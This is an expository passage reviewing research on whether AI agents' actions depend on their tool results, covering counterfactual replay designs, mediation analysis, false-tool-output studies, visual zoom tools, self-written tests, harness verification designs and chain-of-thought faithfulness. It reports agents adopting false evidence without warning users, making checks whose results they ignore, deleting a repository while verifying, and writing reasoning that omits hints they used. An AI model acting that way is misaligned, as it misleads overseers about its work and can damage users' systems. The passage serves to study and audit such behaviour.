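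An agent can also leave a tool's report unread because it has the same information elsewhere. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. Each simulation produces a report, and the agent can also request a second file that lists chosen quantities with more digits. The researchers either pasted the report into the conversation or saved it as a file and gave the agent a table of contents. When the report was a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, and they often answered from the second file.

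This led to some strange errors. In one run, the report gave a solution's pH as 2.751, and the second file gave it as 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750, although 2.751 was one of the options.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could re-run all 11,007 simulations and check where each wrong answer came from. For each run, they checked whether the agent had computed the right value, then seen it, and then answered with it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often when the report was saved as when it was pasted. But after seeing the right value, the three GPT models answered correctly 94% to 99% of the time with a pasted report and 82% to 89% of the time with a saved one.

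To rule out differences in the simulations themselves, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions at the first successful simulation. They then continued each run three times with the report pasted in and three times with it saved as a file. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report pasted in and 61.8% with it saved as a file, so the delivery method alone lowered accuracy by 9.4 points. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. When told which file was authoritative, they returned to the report and answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value.

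The finding by Zhang and colleagues matters for experiments that falsify tool results, although their own study falsified none. If an experimenter changes a value in the report but not in the second file, an agent that reads only the second file will answer as before. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the simulation. A refund agent that exports the ledger to its own spreadsheet creates the same problem. The experimenter has to change every copy of the fact or limit the conclusion to the copy that changed.

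### Accepting results that are wrong

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what 14 models do when a tool returns a false answer. The tools were web search, a code executor for arithmetic, and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarised documents for the first). In each case the researchers took a correct result and altered only the part that mattered for the answer.

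They report an adoption rate and an override rate. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, counting only runs in which a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same measure on items the model could already answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
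| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of overreliance. For web search, the false answer was often one that used to be true, such as Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor. A model with out-of-date knowledge might give that answer without searching, and this would count as adoption. The override rate mostly avoids this problem by counting only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. This also excludes questions on which the agent had no choice but to trust the tool.

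Adoption fell when the false search results were less plausible. It dropped to 36.9% when they contained invented names or implausible values, such as a chancellor called "Teslan Fengrave", and to 12.6% when they contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name.

The four GPT models had less need for the tool in the arithmetic test, where they solved 85% to 94% of the problems without it. Yet they adopted its false output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve alone. Six models adopted the altered numbers in 40.2% of cases when the numbers came from the tool, but in only 1.8% when the same numbers were presented as information from the user. These two conditions also differed in whether the agent could call tools, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap. The result is still a reason for caution about experiments that only label a statement's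 source in the prompt, as Liao and colleagues did.

Agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic runs where they adopted the false content. Yet two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs where they went on to give the false number. Instructing agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little, cutting adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for arithmetic across six models.

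Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found even stronger deference to a prediction tool. Their agent classified research papers by subject and could consult a graph neural network, a model that bases its predictions on both the items and the links between them. The agent's answers matched the network's in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. The agent could make a separate call for a score meant to flag papers the network was likely to misclassify, but in 83% of cases it made only one call.

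Wang and Vemuri measured agreement but never altered the network's output, so the agent might have reached the same answers without it. This is unlikely, because the agent's answers without the tool matched its answers with the tool only 17% to 37% of the time. A direct test would change the predicted subject and check whether the agent's answer also changed.

The near-total deference may also be particular to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model. A Mistral model and an OLMo model of similar size agreed with the network 53% and 60% of the time. Within the Qwen2.5 family, agreement rose from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion, which Wang and Vemuri interpret as stronger models deferring more. But Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false results less often, so the trend probably doesn't extend far beyond these small models.

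In all these experiments, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the tool result, and an auditor who wanted only a large D would approve. Whether the dependence is a fault turns on what else the agent knew. For a refund agent, sensible responses to an altered ledger entry might look like this:

| Altered ledger entry | Other evidence the agent has | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "not duplicate" | Only the customer's word | Withhold the refund |
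| "duplicate" | The payment processor's log shows one charge | Investigate the conflict before paying |
| "duplicate, refund $4,999" | The charge was $49.99 | Reject the amount |
| No record returned | Only the customer's word | Try again, then refer the case to a person |

An agent that always follows the ledger acts correctly in the first row, because it can't know that the experimenter falsified the entry, but it pays out wrongly in the second and third. So an experiment needs some cases in which the altered result is the best evidence available and others in which the agent has good reason to doubt it.

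### Correct answers after false evidence

An agent can still reach the correct answer after receiving false evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It replaced one tool output that the answer relied on with a false one, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. This produced 3,175 altered runs across three models. Of the judged runs, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer, and 54.8% did so without the agent acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both percentages are shares of all judged runs, the agent didn't acknowledge the error in about five in eight of the runs that ended correctly.

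A silent recovery is hard to interpret because the final answer is the same whether the agent searched again and replaced the false value without comment, already knew the answer, or found another route that didn't need the altered output. Only the first involves correcting the false evidence with better evidence. Looking only at final answers would reveal an effect of at most 12.5 points, and some of the failures counted in that figure might also have occurred on an unaltered re-run.

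GPT-4.1 recovered much more often than Llama 3.3 70B, in 94% to 98% of the conditions tested compared with 71% to 78%, though both models are old. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluent text was wrong.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the same difference across 1,920 runs with six models, most of them with one injected fault. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so only about 32 points of the 58.8% can be attributed to the wrong value. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

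Recovering from a false tool result helps a refund agent less than it helps an agent that answers questions, which can correct itself at any point before it replies. If a refund agent pays because of a false record and then discovers the mistake, it has already sent the money. The experimenter should therefore record whether the agent ever attempted the refund, as well as how the run ended.

### How to design the test

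Suppose an auditor has a recorded run in which the ledger returned "duplicate" and the agent paid. The auditor restores the run to the moment before the result arrived, supplies a different result and lets the agent continue. Several choices in the design of this experiment determine what the auditor can conclude from the outcome.

An altered result should be one the tool could plausibly return. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) used a simulated shop and changed an order's status only to another status that the shop uses. They also tried a false payment identifier and an error message. They then read the probabilities of the agent's 17 possible next actions directly from the model, Qwen3-8B.

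In most cases, one next action already had nearly all the probability before the record was altered. In the less certain cases, the error message changed the most likely action in 15 of 22, the false status in 6 of 20 and the false identifier in none of 16. An auditor who tested only with error messages would greatly overestimate how much this model's actions depend on the contents of its records. Some false statuses also made the model more likely to change data and less likely to reread the record, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

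Changing a single field can make a record contradict itself. If the status is changed to "not duplicate" but another field still lists the charge that was duplicated, the agent may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the new status. Changing both fields avoids this, but then the auditor cannot tell which one mattered.

Altering records in both directions also helps, because an agent that stops whenever anything looks unusual will pass a test that only changes "duplicate" to "not duplicate". Changing "not duplicate" to "duplicate" shows whether the agent will pay when the evidence supports paying.

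**An identical history.** The two sets of runs should share every word up to the altered result, because seemingly irrelevant text can change what an agent does. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door to open and let it inspect a key first, though the inspection could only repeat what the model had already been told. With no earlier conversation, the model inspected a key in 14 of 48 sessions. When the conversation began with the user remarking that penguins are birds and the assistant replying "Understood", the model inspected a key in none of 48. The model used the same key in both sessions of every pair. If only one set of refund runs contained such an exchange, the auditor could mistake its effect for the effect of the record.

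The software environment also has to be the same. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* restored 24 saved states into a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored states' hashes matched the originals, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at a low failure rate and 20 of 24 at a higher one, because the saved state didn't include the random number generator's position. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would have missed the fault. Saving and restoring the generator's position fixed it.

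These experiments need enough repeats, including runs with unaltered tool results, because a single comparison can mislead badly. In Kraishan's end-state results, nearly all of the apparent disruption from a plausible wrong value was ordinary variation between runs. The agent left the environment in the same state as in a clean run 60.4% of the time after a tool returned such a value, but two clean runs of the same task matched each other only 63.3% of the time. Fixing the random seed may not help with a commercial model. *Attributing Agent Failures* reports that when identical requests were re-sent with the same seed to one hosted model, none of four comparable replies matched the original.

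The number of repeats depends on how small an effect the auditor needs to detect. Distinguishing refund rates of 0.95 and 0.90 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 430 runs in each condition, while a handful would be enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.10. The unaltered agent also needs to issue refunds often enough for a drop in the rate to be detectable. *ReplayRCA*, which tests repairs to failed runs, selects its test cases for a similar reason, since a run that often succeeds when replayed without changes leaves little room for a repair to show an effect.

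After altering a tool result, the auditor can either measure only the agent's next action or let the run continue to the end. Xu and colleagues measured the next action, which gives exact probabilities without repeated sampling but requires access to the model's probabilities. They also measured later steps with the remaining tool results held fixed. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* let the agent continue freely with unaltered tool results, which gave it a chance to find the truth.

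These designs can give very different values of D for the same agent. Suppose that after reading "not duplicate" in the ledger, the agent usually looks at the payment processor's log before deciding:

| What the auditor measures | Refund rate after "duplicate" | Refund rate after "not duplicate" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the next call is a refund | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Whether the run ends in a refund, with the log still showing a duplicate | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
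| Whether the run ends in a refund, with the log changed to match the ledger | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The first row shows that the agent reacts to the ledger. The second shows that the processor's log can overrule the ledger, which may be what the operator wants. The third is closest to a case in which the charge really isn't a duplicate, so it best indicates whether the agent's checks as a whole would stop a mistaken refund.

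Replaying the agent's later messages word for word is a poor fourth option, because they may still repeat the original result.

Changing a tool result without changing the environment can also create a situation that could not occur in a real run. *Attributing Agent Failures* describes an agent whose mistake has already damaged its environment. If the experimenter edits the mistake out of the history, the environment is still damaged and no longer matches the record. To measure the mistake's full effect, the experimenter has to restart the run from before it happened. A lookup only reads data, so the auditor of a refund agent can avoid most of this problem by changing the underlying database before the lookup runs.

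### From an average to one payment

Even a well-designed experiment usually produces an average over many cases, but an auditor may need to know whether one particular payment depended on the evidence. In Lin and colleagues' DeepSeek results, for example, 42 cases had a complete pair of runs. The agent acted in 41 of them with the original records and in 22 with the decisive record withheld. Under Tian and Pearl's bounds, those rates give a probability of between 0.46 and 0.49 that an action picked at random from the 41 depended on the record being available.

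That range is narrow, but it describes the 41 cases as a group. The agent might have needed the record in 19 cases and been certain to act without it in the other 22, so that each action either definitely depended on the record or definitely didn't. Or the agent might have had about a 54% chance of acting without the record in every case, so that each action had the same probability of depending on it. One altered run per case can't distinguish these possibilities.

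Repeating each case would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the auditor ran every altered case five times, all five runs would agree in every case under the first possibility, but in only about 7% of cases under the second. The truth is probably in between. Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek's average response to withheld evidence was the same in two harnesses, but its decisions differed between them in 6 of the 43 withheld cases. Some of those differences may be due to the harness and others to chance.

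An auditor investigating one payment should therefore run the test many times from that payment's own history. If that history is incomplete or the provider has retired the model, the average from other cases is still useful as a starting estimate, but it could be far from the true value for that payment.

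## Experiments that separate the result of a check from the act of checking

A refund agent may issue a refund because of what its lookup returned, or just because it made the lookup. To measure these two effects separately, an experimenter has to vary the lookup and its result independently.

### Two routes from a lookup to a refund

The lookup can affect the refund along two routes:

```
lookup call → record returned → refund
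lookup call → refund
```

The effect along the top route is *indirect* because it passes through the record, which statisticians call a mediator, while the effect along the bottom route is *direct*. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) describes the usual question as how much of an effect went through the mediator and how much went other ways.

Suppose the experimenter can set each part by hand. To keep the call but remove the evidence, the harness returns a record about some unrelated charge. To supply the evidence without a call, the experimenter pastes the right record into the conversation unasked. Imagine that the agent then refunds at these rates:

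| | Agent sees nothing about the charge | Agent sees "duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes no call | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Agent calls the lookup | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Making the call and reading the record together raise the refund rate from 0.25 to 0.95, a total effect of 0.70. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines natural direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is the change from making the call when the agent still sees only what it would have seen without it, which is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The indirect effect is the change from supplying the record when the agent makes no call, which is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

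The direct and indirect effects add up to 1.20, far more than the total effect of 0.70, because either the call or the record by itself is nearly enough to produce the refund. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from calling to not calling with the record in view. Here that is 0.55 − (0.80 − 0.95) = 0.70. The total also splits into 0.65 for the call and 0.05 that the record adds once the agent has made the call.

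The share that went through the record is 0.55 on one split and 0.05 on the other. An auditor usually needs the 0.05, because the agent did make the call and the auditor wants to know whether the result then mattered. *Direct and Indirect Effects: An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) explains that Pearl also defined a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter holds the mediator at one chosen value with and without the call. For this agent, that effect is 0.65 when it has no information about the charge and 0.15 when it can see "duplicate", so a figure for "the effect of calling" also means little unless we know what the agent could see.

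### Switching an image tool off, or breaking it

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, applied this scheme to six models that can zoom in on part of a picture before answering a question about it. In their graph, the zoom call is the action, the enlarged crop is the observation, and the model's reply is the answer. They intervened at three levels, by turning the tool on or off, corrupting every crop in a run, and replacing a single crop.

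The table gives accuracy on V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about fine details. In the corrupted runs, each zoom returned a crop of the right shape from a random place in the same picture.

| Model | Tool off | Tool on | Wrong crops | Wrong crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | — |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | — |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | — |
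| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |

Access to the zoom tool raised scores on V* by 0 to 6.9 percentage points. On other benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on one to a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on another. This comparison corresponds to the total effect, so it can't show whether a gain came from the crops or from the act of zooming. The researchers also replaced the system prompt when they disabled the tool, so the comparison includes the effect of that change.

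Wrong crops barely changed DeepEyes's accuracy, even though it zoomed about once per question. In one run, it guessed that a glove was rubber, zoomed in to confirm, received an image of random noise, and answered that the glove did look like rubber. Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but this is much weaker evidence that the model ignored its crops, because it zoomed only about once in ten questions and wrong crops could therefore affect few of its answers.

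At the other extreme, Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models lost between 48 and 64 points. These losses are harder to interpret because they arose partly from the models detecting that the crops were wrong and continuing to make calls. Mini-o3 went from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1. It reached the limit of 12 calls in 85% of its runs, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy recovered from 30.4% to 73.0%.

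Even 73.0% is well below the 84.2% that the same model scored with no tool, so the wrong crops, or the long series of failed calls they triggered, must have done some harm beyond withholding useful evidence. The remaining drop of 18 points therefore overstates the benefit of the real crops, which was closer to 7 points. The size of the drop also depended on the kind of corruption. Without forced answers, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned a plain black image, twice its score with wrong crops. In one of the black-image runs, it described the image as a technical problem and answered from the original picture.

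### Visual Evidence Gain

To isolate one crop, Wang and colleagues interrupted the run and measured which answer the model favoured at that point. They appended the marker that introduces a final answer and read the probabilities of the option letters. Their score, g, is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most probable wrong option, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

They took this reading before the zoom, after the real crop, and after an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the picture. The preceding text and the zoom call were identical in the last two. Visual Evidence Gain is the gain with the real crop minus the gain with the irrelevant one:

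VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_irrelevant − g_before)

The reading before the call cancels, which leaves g_real − g_irrelevant. Both gains are still worth reporting, because the gain with an irrelevant crop estimates how far the model moves towards the correct answer when it makes a call and learns nothing useful. These are the averages over all calls on V*, with small differences due to rounding:

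| Model | Gain with the real crop | Gain with an irrelevant crop | Visual Evidence Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes showed 87% of its gain even when the crop was irrelevant, while nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's gain came from the content of the crop. Someone who looked only at the first column would have concluded that DeepEyes benefits most from its tool.

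I would be cautious about attributing the whole 0.359 to the act of calling, though.

The researchers got the reading before the call by making the model answer when it was about to zoom. A model that normally answers after a tool result may have less settled preferences when interrupted, and almost any crop would then appear to help. Visual Evidence Gain avoids this problem because it takes both readings after a crop.

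Averages over calls also hide variation. Of DeepEyes's calls, 81% had a Visual Evidence Gain within 0.01 of zero, but 13% differed from zero by more than 0.1, so the visual evidence sometimes affected the model. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain averaged +0.28 in runs that ended correctly and −0.20 in runs that ended wrongly. Its crops strongly affected its preferences in both groups, but the opposite signs partly cancel in the overall mean of 0.198. Because the measure is positive only for movement towards the correct answer, an auditor who wants to detect any dependence should look at the size of each value, regardless of sign, as well as the average.

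### Runs classed as "calling without looking"

Wang and colleagues then sorted whole runs into groups. They classed a run as "calling without looking" if it made at least one call and either the model's score was already above 0.95 before the first call or every call had a Visual Evidence Gain below 0.01. On V*, this group contained 34.6% of Mini-o3's runs, 58.6% of Qwen3-VL-4B's, 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 72.8% of DeepEyes's.

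DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have similar shares for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B's score was already above 0.95 before 64% of its calls, compared with 37% for DeepEyes. In the remaining calls, Visual Evidence Gain averaged 0.55 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.10 for DeepEyes. Qwen3-VL-8B often zoomed in unnecessarily, but the crop helped considerably when its initial score was lower.

The group's name is therefore slightly misleading for runs that began with a confident, correct answer. A useful crop could hardly raise their scores, and the experiment compared it only with an irrelevant crop. A crop that contradicted the answer might still have changed the model's answer, just as a "not duplicate" result might stop a refund agent that had already seen a convincing bank statement.

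The rule also counts only positive gains. If a run's single crop pushed the model strongly towards a wrong answer, its Visual Evidence Gain would be negative, and the run would count as "calling without looking" even though the crop had a large effect. This probably happened in some of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures, where the highest gain in each run averaged −0.43. It can't have happened in many runs, because the model answered 91% of the questions correctly.

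Other evidence suggests that the grouping reflects a real difference between runs. The model wrote its eventual answer before the first call in about 58% of the group's runs, compared with about 28% of the runs that Wang and colleagues classed as using the tool effectively. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the effective runs made up only 21% of the total but accounted for all of the tool's 6.9-point benefit. Mini-o3's share ranged from about 30% to 45% as the thresholds changed, and the other models' shares varied less.

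Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is training that rewards only the final answer. A run that used its crop and a run that ignored it earn the same reward if both give the correct answer, so such training does not favor using the evidence. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. A test would need training runs that differ only in the reward, but the models in the audit also differ in data and tools.

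### Masking the evidence that a medical agent adopted

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, tested an agent that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a given condition, such as an enlarged heart. The agent can call a tool that returns a probability of its own, sometimes with the region of the image that supports it. A fixed formula then combines the two:

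new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × tool's probability

The model decides whether to call the tool, but the formula determines how far the result moves the belief. If α is 0.5, lowering the tool's probability by 0.2 always lowers the belief by 0.1. The design therefore guarantees that the belief depends to some extent on the result.

The best version of the agent adopted evidence in 77 of 200 cases. Huang and colleagues masked the region used in each of the 77 and evaluated the agent again. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (lower is better), rose from 0.441 to 0.470. An agent that always answered 50% would score 0.25, so this agent did badly on these cases even with the full image.

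Because the test includes only the 77 cases in which the agent used evidence, it estimates the effect of masking in those cases and not in the other 123, in which the agent never called the tool. This selection also makes an effect more likely, since the formula had already mixed the evidence into the agent's belief in all 77. An agent that consulted its tool in only one of every hundred cases could pass the same test.

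Because the agent samples its actions, it might not have called the tool again in some of the 77 cases even with the image unmasked. Re-running those cases without the mask would measure how often this happens.

The experiment also needs a control that masks random regions. Huang and colleagues report this control for the tool by itself, but not for the agent. Covering a region that human annotators had marked lowered the tool's score by 0.133, and covering a random region lowered it by 0.084, so most of the first drop could have come from covering any part of the image.

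Masking the X-ray also changes the image given to the agent's own model, so it can't separate the effect of the tool's result from the effect of the image itself. The change to the model's input may even explain the observed effect, because the paper describes the evidence source in this version of the agent as non-visual, and it is unclear how masking would have altered it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the crop that the tool returned.

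### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 coding-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. Under the standard prompt, whether agents wrote their own tests had little relation to success. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the issues and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%.

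Differences between models could explain that pattern, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt. They asked two models that had written tests less often to write new test files, and asked two that had written tests often not to.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 |
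| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 |

None of the changes in the totals is statistically significant. Asking Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests halved the text it had to process, and its total fell by 13 issues. The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of 32 issues to a gain of 6, so the tests could still have had a modest benefit.

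The prompt changed whether an agent wrote new test files, which corresponds to turning the image tool on or off. The experiment did not change any test's result, so it does not show that the agents ignored their tests. An agent that stopped writing test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly, and might have obtained the same information that way. If so, the totals would hardly change even if every agent responded to every failure it saw.

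Effects in opposite directions could also cancel. A sound test can lead an agent to correct a bad fix, but a test with a wrong expectation can lead it to break a good one. GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 466 issues under the new prompt, where it gained 24 solutions and lost 24. Cancelling effects could produce this result, but so could random variation between runs, and Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue. Some of the original runs also used different versions of the agent software or a different route to the model, so the researchers don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

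The contents of the tests are another reason to examine individual runs. On issues it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check a condition. A failed condition stops the program with an error, but a wrong printed value has no effect unless the model reads it and recognises that it is wrong. Agents are much worse at responding to plausible wrong values than to errors. A direct experiment on dependence would change a test's output from failure to success before the agent reads it, then measure whether the agent still revises its fix.

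### When a check fails, and when it should have

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to linking the result of a check with what the agent did next. The researchers ran ten agents three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three language models read each trace, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and judged whether its next round of checks exposed an error. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader. They therefore knew whether the first and final solutions were right, and what the agent's checks indicated.

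In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a full proof and compiled it, and the compiler reported that one step didn't fit. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote the step, and compiled the proof successfully. The averages across the ten agents are less encouraging:

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Agents that checked their first complete solution | 99.5% |
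| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Exposed errors where the solution really was wrong | 92.7% |
| Solutions that passed the checks and really were right | 51.5% |
| Wrong solutions repaired after the checks exposed an error | 49.4% |

First solutions were correct 31.9% of the time overall and about 52% of the time when they passed the agent's own checks. Depending on a check is useful only to the extent that the check detects errors. An agent that stops because its checks passed is acting on their result, so a test with altered results could find a large D, but the agent would still submit wrong work nearly half the time.

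The 49.4% repair rate is hard to interpret as a measure of dependence. The judges counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent failed to notice it. The unrepaired errors therefore include some that agents overlooked and others that they understood and tried to fix but couldn't. Skill plays a part, since the rate ranged from 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.7% for GLM-5.2.

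Comparing exposed errors with those that the first round of checks missed is more informative. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first solution and the last. Multiplying out the published rates for each agent suggests that repairs of exposed errors contributed about 18.5 of those points. The other 7 or so came from runs where the first round had exposed nothing, so at least about a quarter of the missed errors were also gone by the end. The agents may have found them in later checks or revised their work for other reasons. Exposing an error therefore seems to make a repair more likely, but agents also make successful revisions when no error has been exposed. The gap between the two repair rates isn't an estimate of D, because exposed errors may be easier to fix and Luo and colleagues altered no results.

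They did show that training can improve this stage. A small model worked until it had a complete solution, a stronger model then checked and repaired that solution, and the small model learned only from the stronger model's part. Across three models, success on Terminal-Bench rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training on the stronger model's entire runs helped less, with gains of 1.1 to 8.6 points. But the training data kept only runs that ended correctly, so it may also have included unnecessary checks that happened to precede a correct answer.

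### Reminders, rejections and critics

A harness can also make agents check more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of doing this with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of the same two benchmarks. Some designs added an instruction at the start or sent reminders during the work. Others intervened when the agent tried to finish, asking it to look again or rejecting its work. In four designs, a separate model acted as a critic, ran its own checks and returned its findings to the agent. The changes in accuracy are in percentage points, averaged across the seven models:

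| Type of design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to the unmodified harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Intervention at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

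In the unmodified harness on Terminal-Bench, agents ran a recognised check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns, before editing again or finishing. This is compatible with the 99.5% that Luo and colleagues found, because they measured whether an agent checked its completed solution at least once and counted simple inspections such as printing a file.

After a user message reminded them to check their work, agents ran some command within two turns 90% to 97% of the time, but ran a recognised check only 58% to 72% of the time. Even a real check can test the wrong thing. DeepSeek V4-Flash was supposed to speed up a database query without changing its output. After a reminder, it confirmed that the output was unchanged but missed the speed requirement.

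Of these designs, the ones that reject the agent's work are the most like showing it an irrelevant crop, because the agent learns that it should continue but the rejection doesn't identify a particular fault. On Terminal-Bench, agents still changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs where a rejection arrived as a user message. A critic can instead supply evidence of a fault. One critic ran an agent's text-matching pattern on a line where the date came before the IP address and showed that the pattern missed it. The agent then corrected the pattern.

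Averaging the designs of each kind gives a rough estimate of how much a critic's findings add. On Terminal-Bench, the four critics improved accuracy by 7.7 points on average and the three rejection designs by 4.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the averages were 5.4 and 5.2, so telling the agent to continue helped almost as much as telling it what was wrong, though it cost about 1.5 times as much as the unmodified harness. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the findings' content, because a rejected agent runs more checks of its own and gets real evidence from them. With so few tasks, differences of a point or two may also be noise. A cleaner experiment would give the agent either the critic's real findings or equally specific findings from an unrelated task, then compare the revisions.

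Checking can also affect the outcome by changing the environment. In one task, agents had to set up a server that published a website from a code repository. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in the unmodified harness. When instructed to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed a script the server needed, and the agent failed the task even though it rebuilt the repository. Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the same task after being asked to recheck its work, because it left its test pages on the site. In both cases, carrying out the check caused the damage, regardless of the check's result. A refund agent's lookup is safer in this respect if it only reads the record.

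## The agent's own stated reasoning

Before issuing a refund, an agent may write "I checked the record and it shows a duplicate, so I will refund." Many models write reasoning like this, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Readers may take it as an explanation of the action. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the count was 17 of 27.

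Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer or action. It can go wrong in two ways:

| | The reasoning cites the record | The reasoning doesn't cite the record |
|---|---|---|
| The refund depended on the record | Accurate | Omission |
| The refund didn't depend on the record | False citation | Accurate |

Omissions matter most to someone looking for a hidden influence, such as an instruction in the memo field. False citations matter more to an auditor checking a verification step, because they make a useless check look effective. Agent B refunds almost as often after "not duplicate" as after "duplicate", so when it writes that it is refunding because of the record, the citation is nearly always false.

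### Hidden cues and damaged reasoning

Most early research measured what models left out of their stated reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted cues that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

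Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* gives an example of such a hint, a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). The models switched to the hinted option much more often than to other options, so the hints clearly affected their answers. But the rate at which the models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%.

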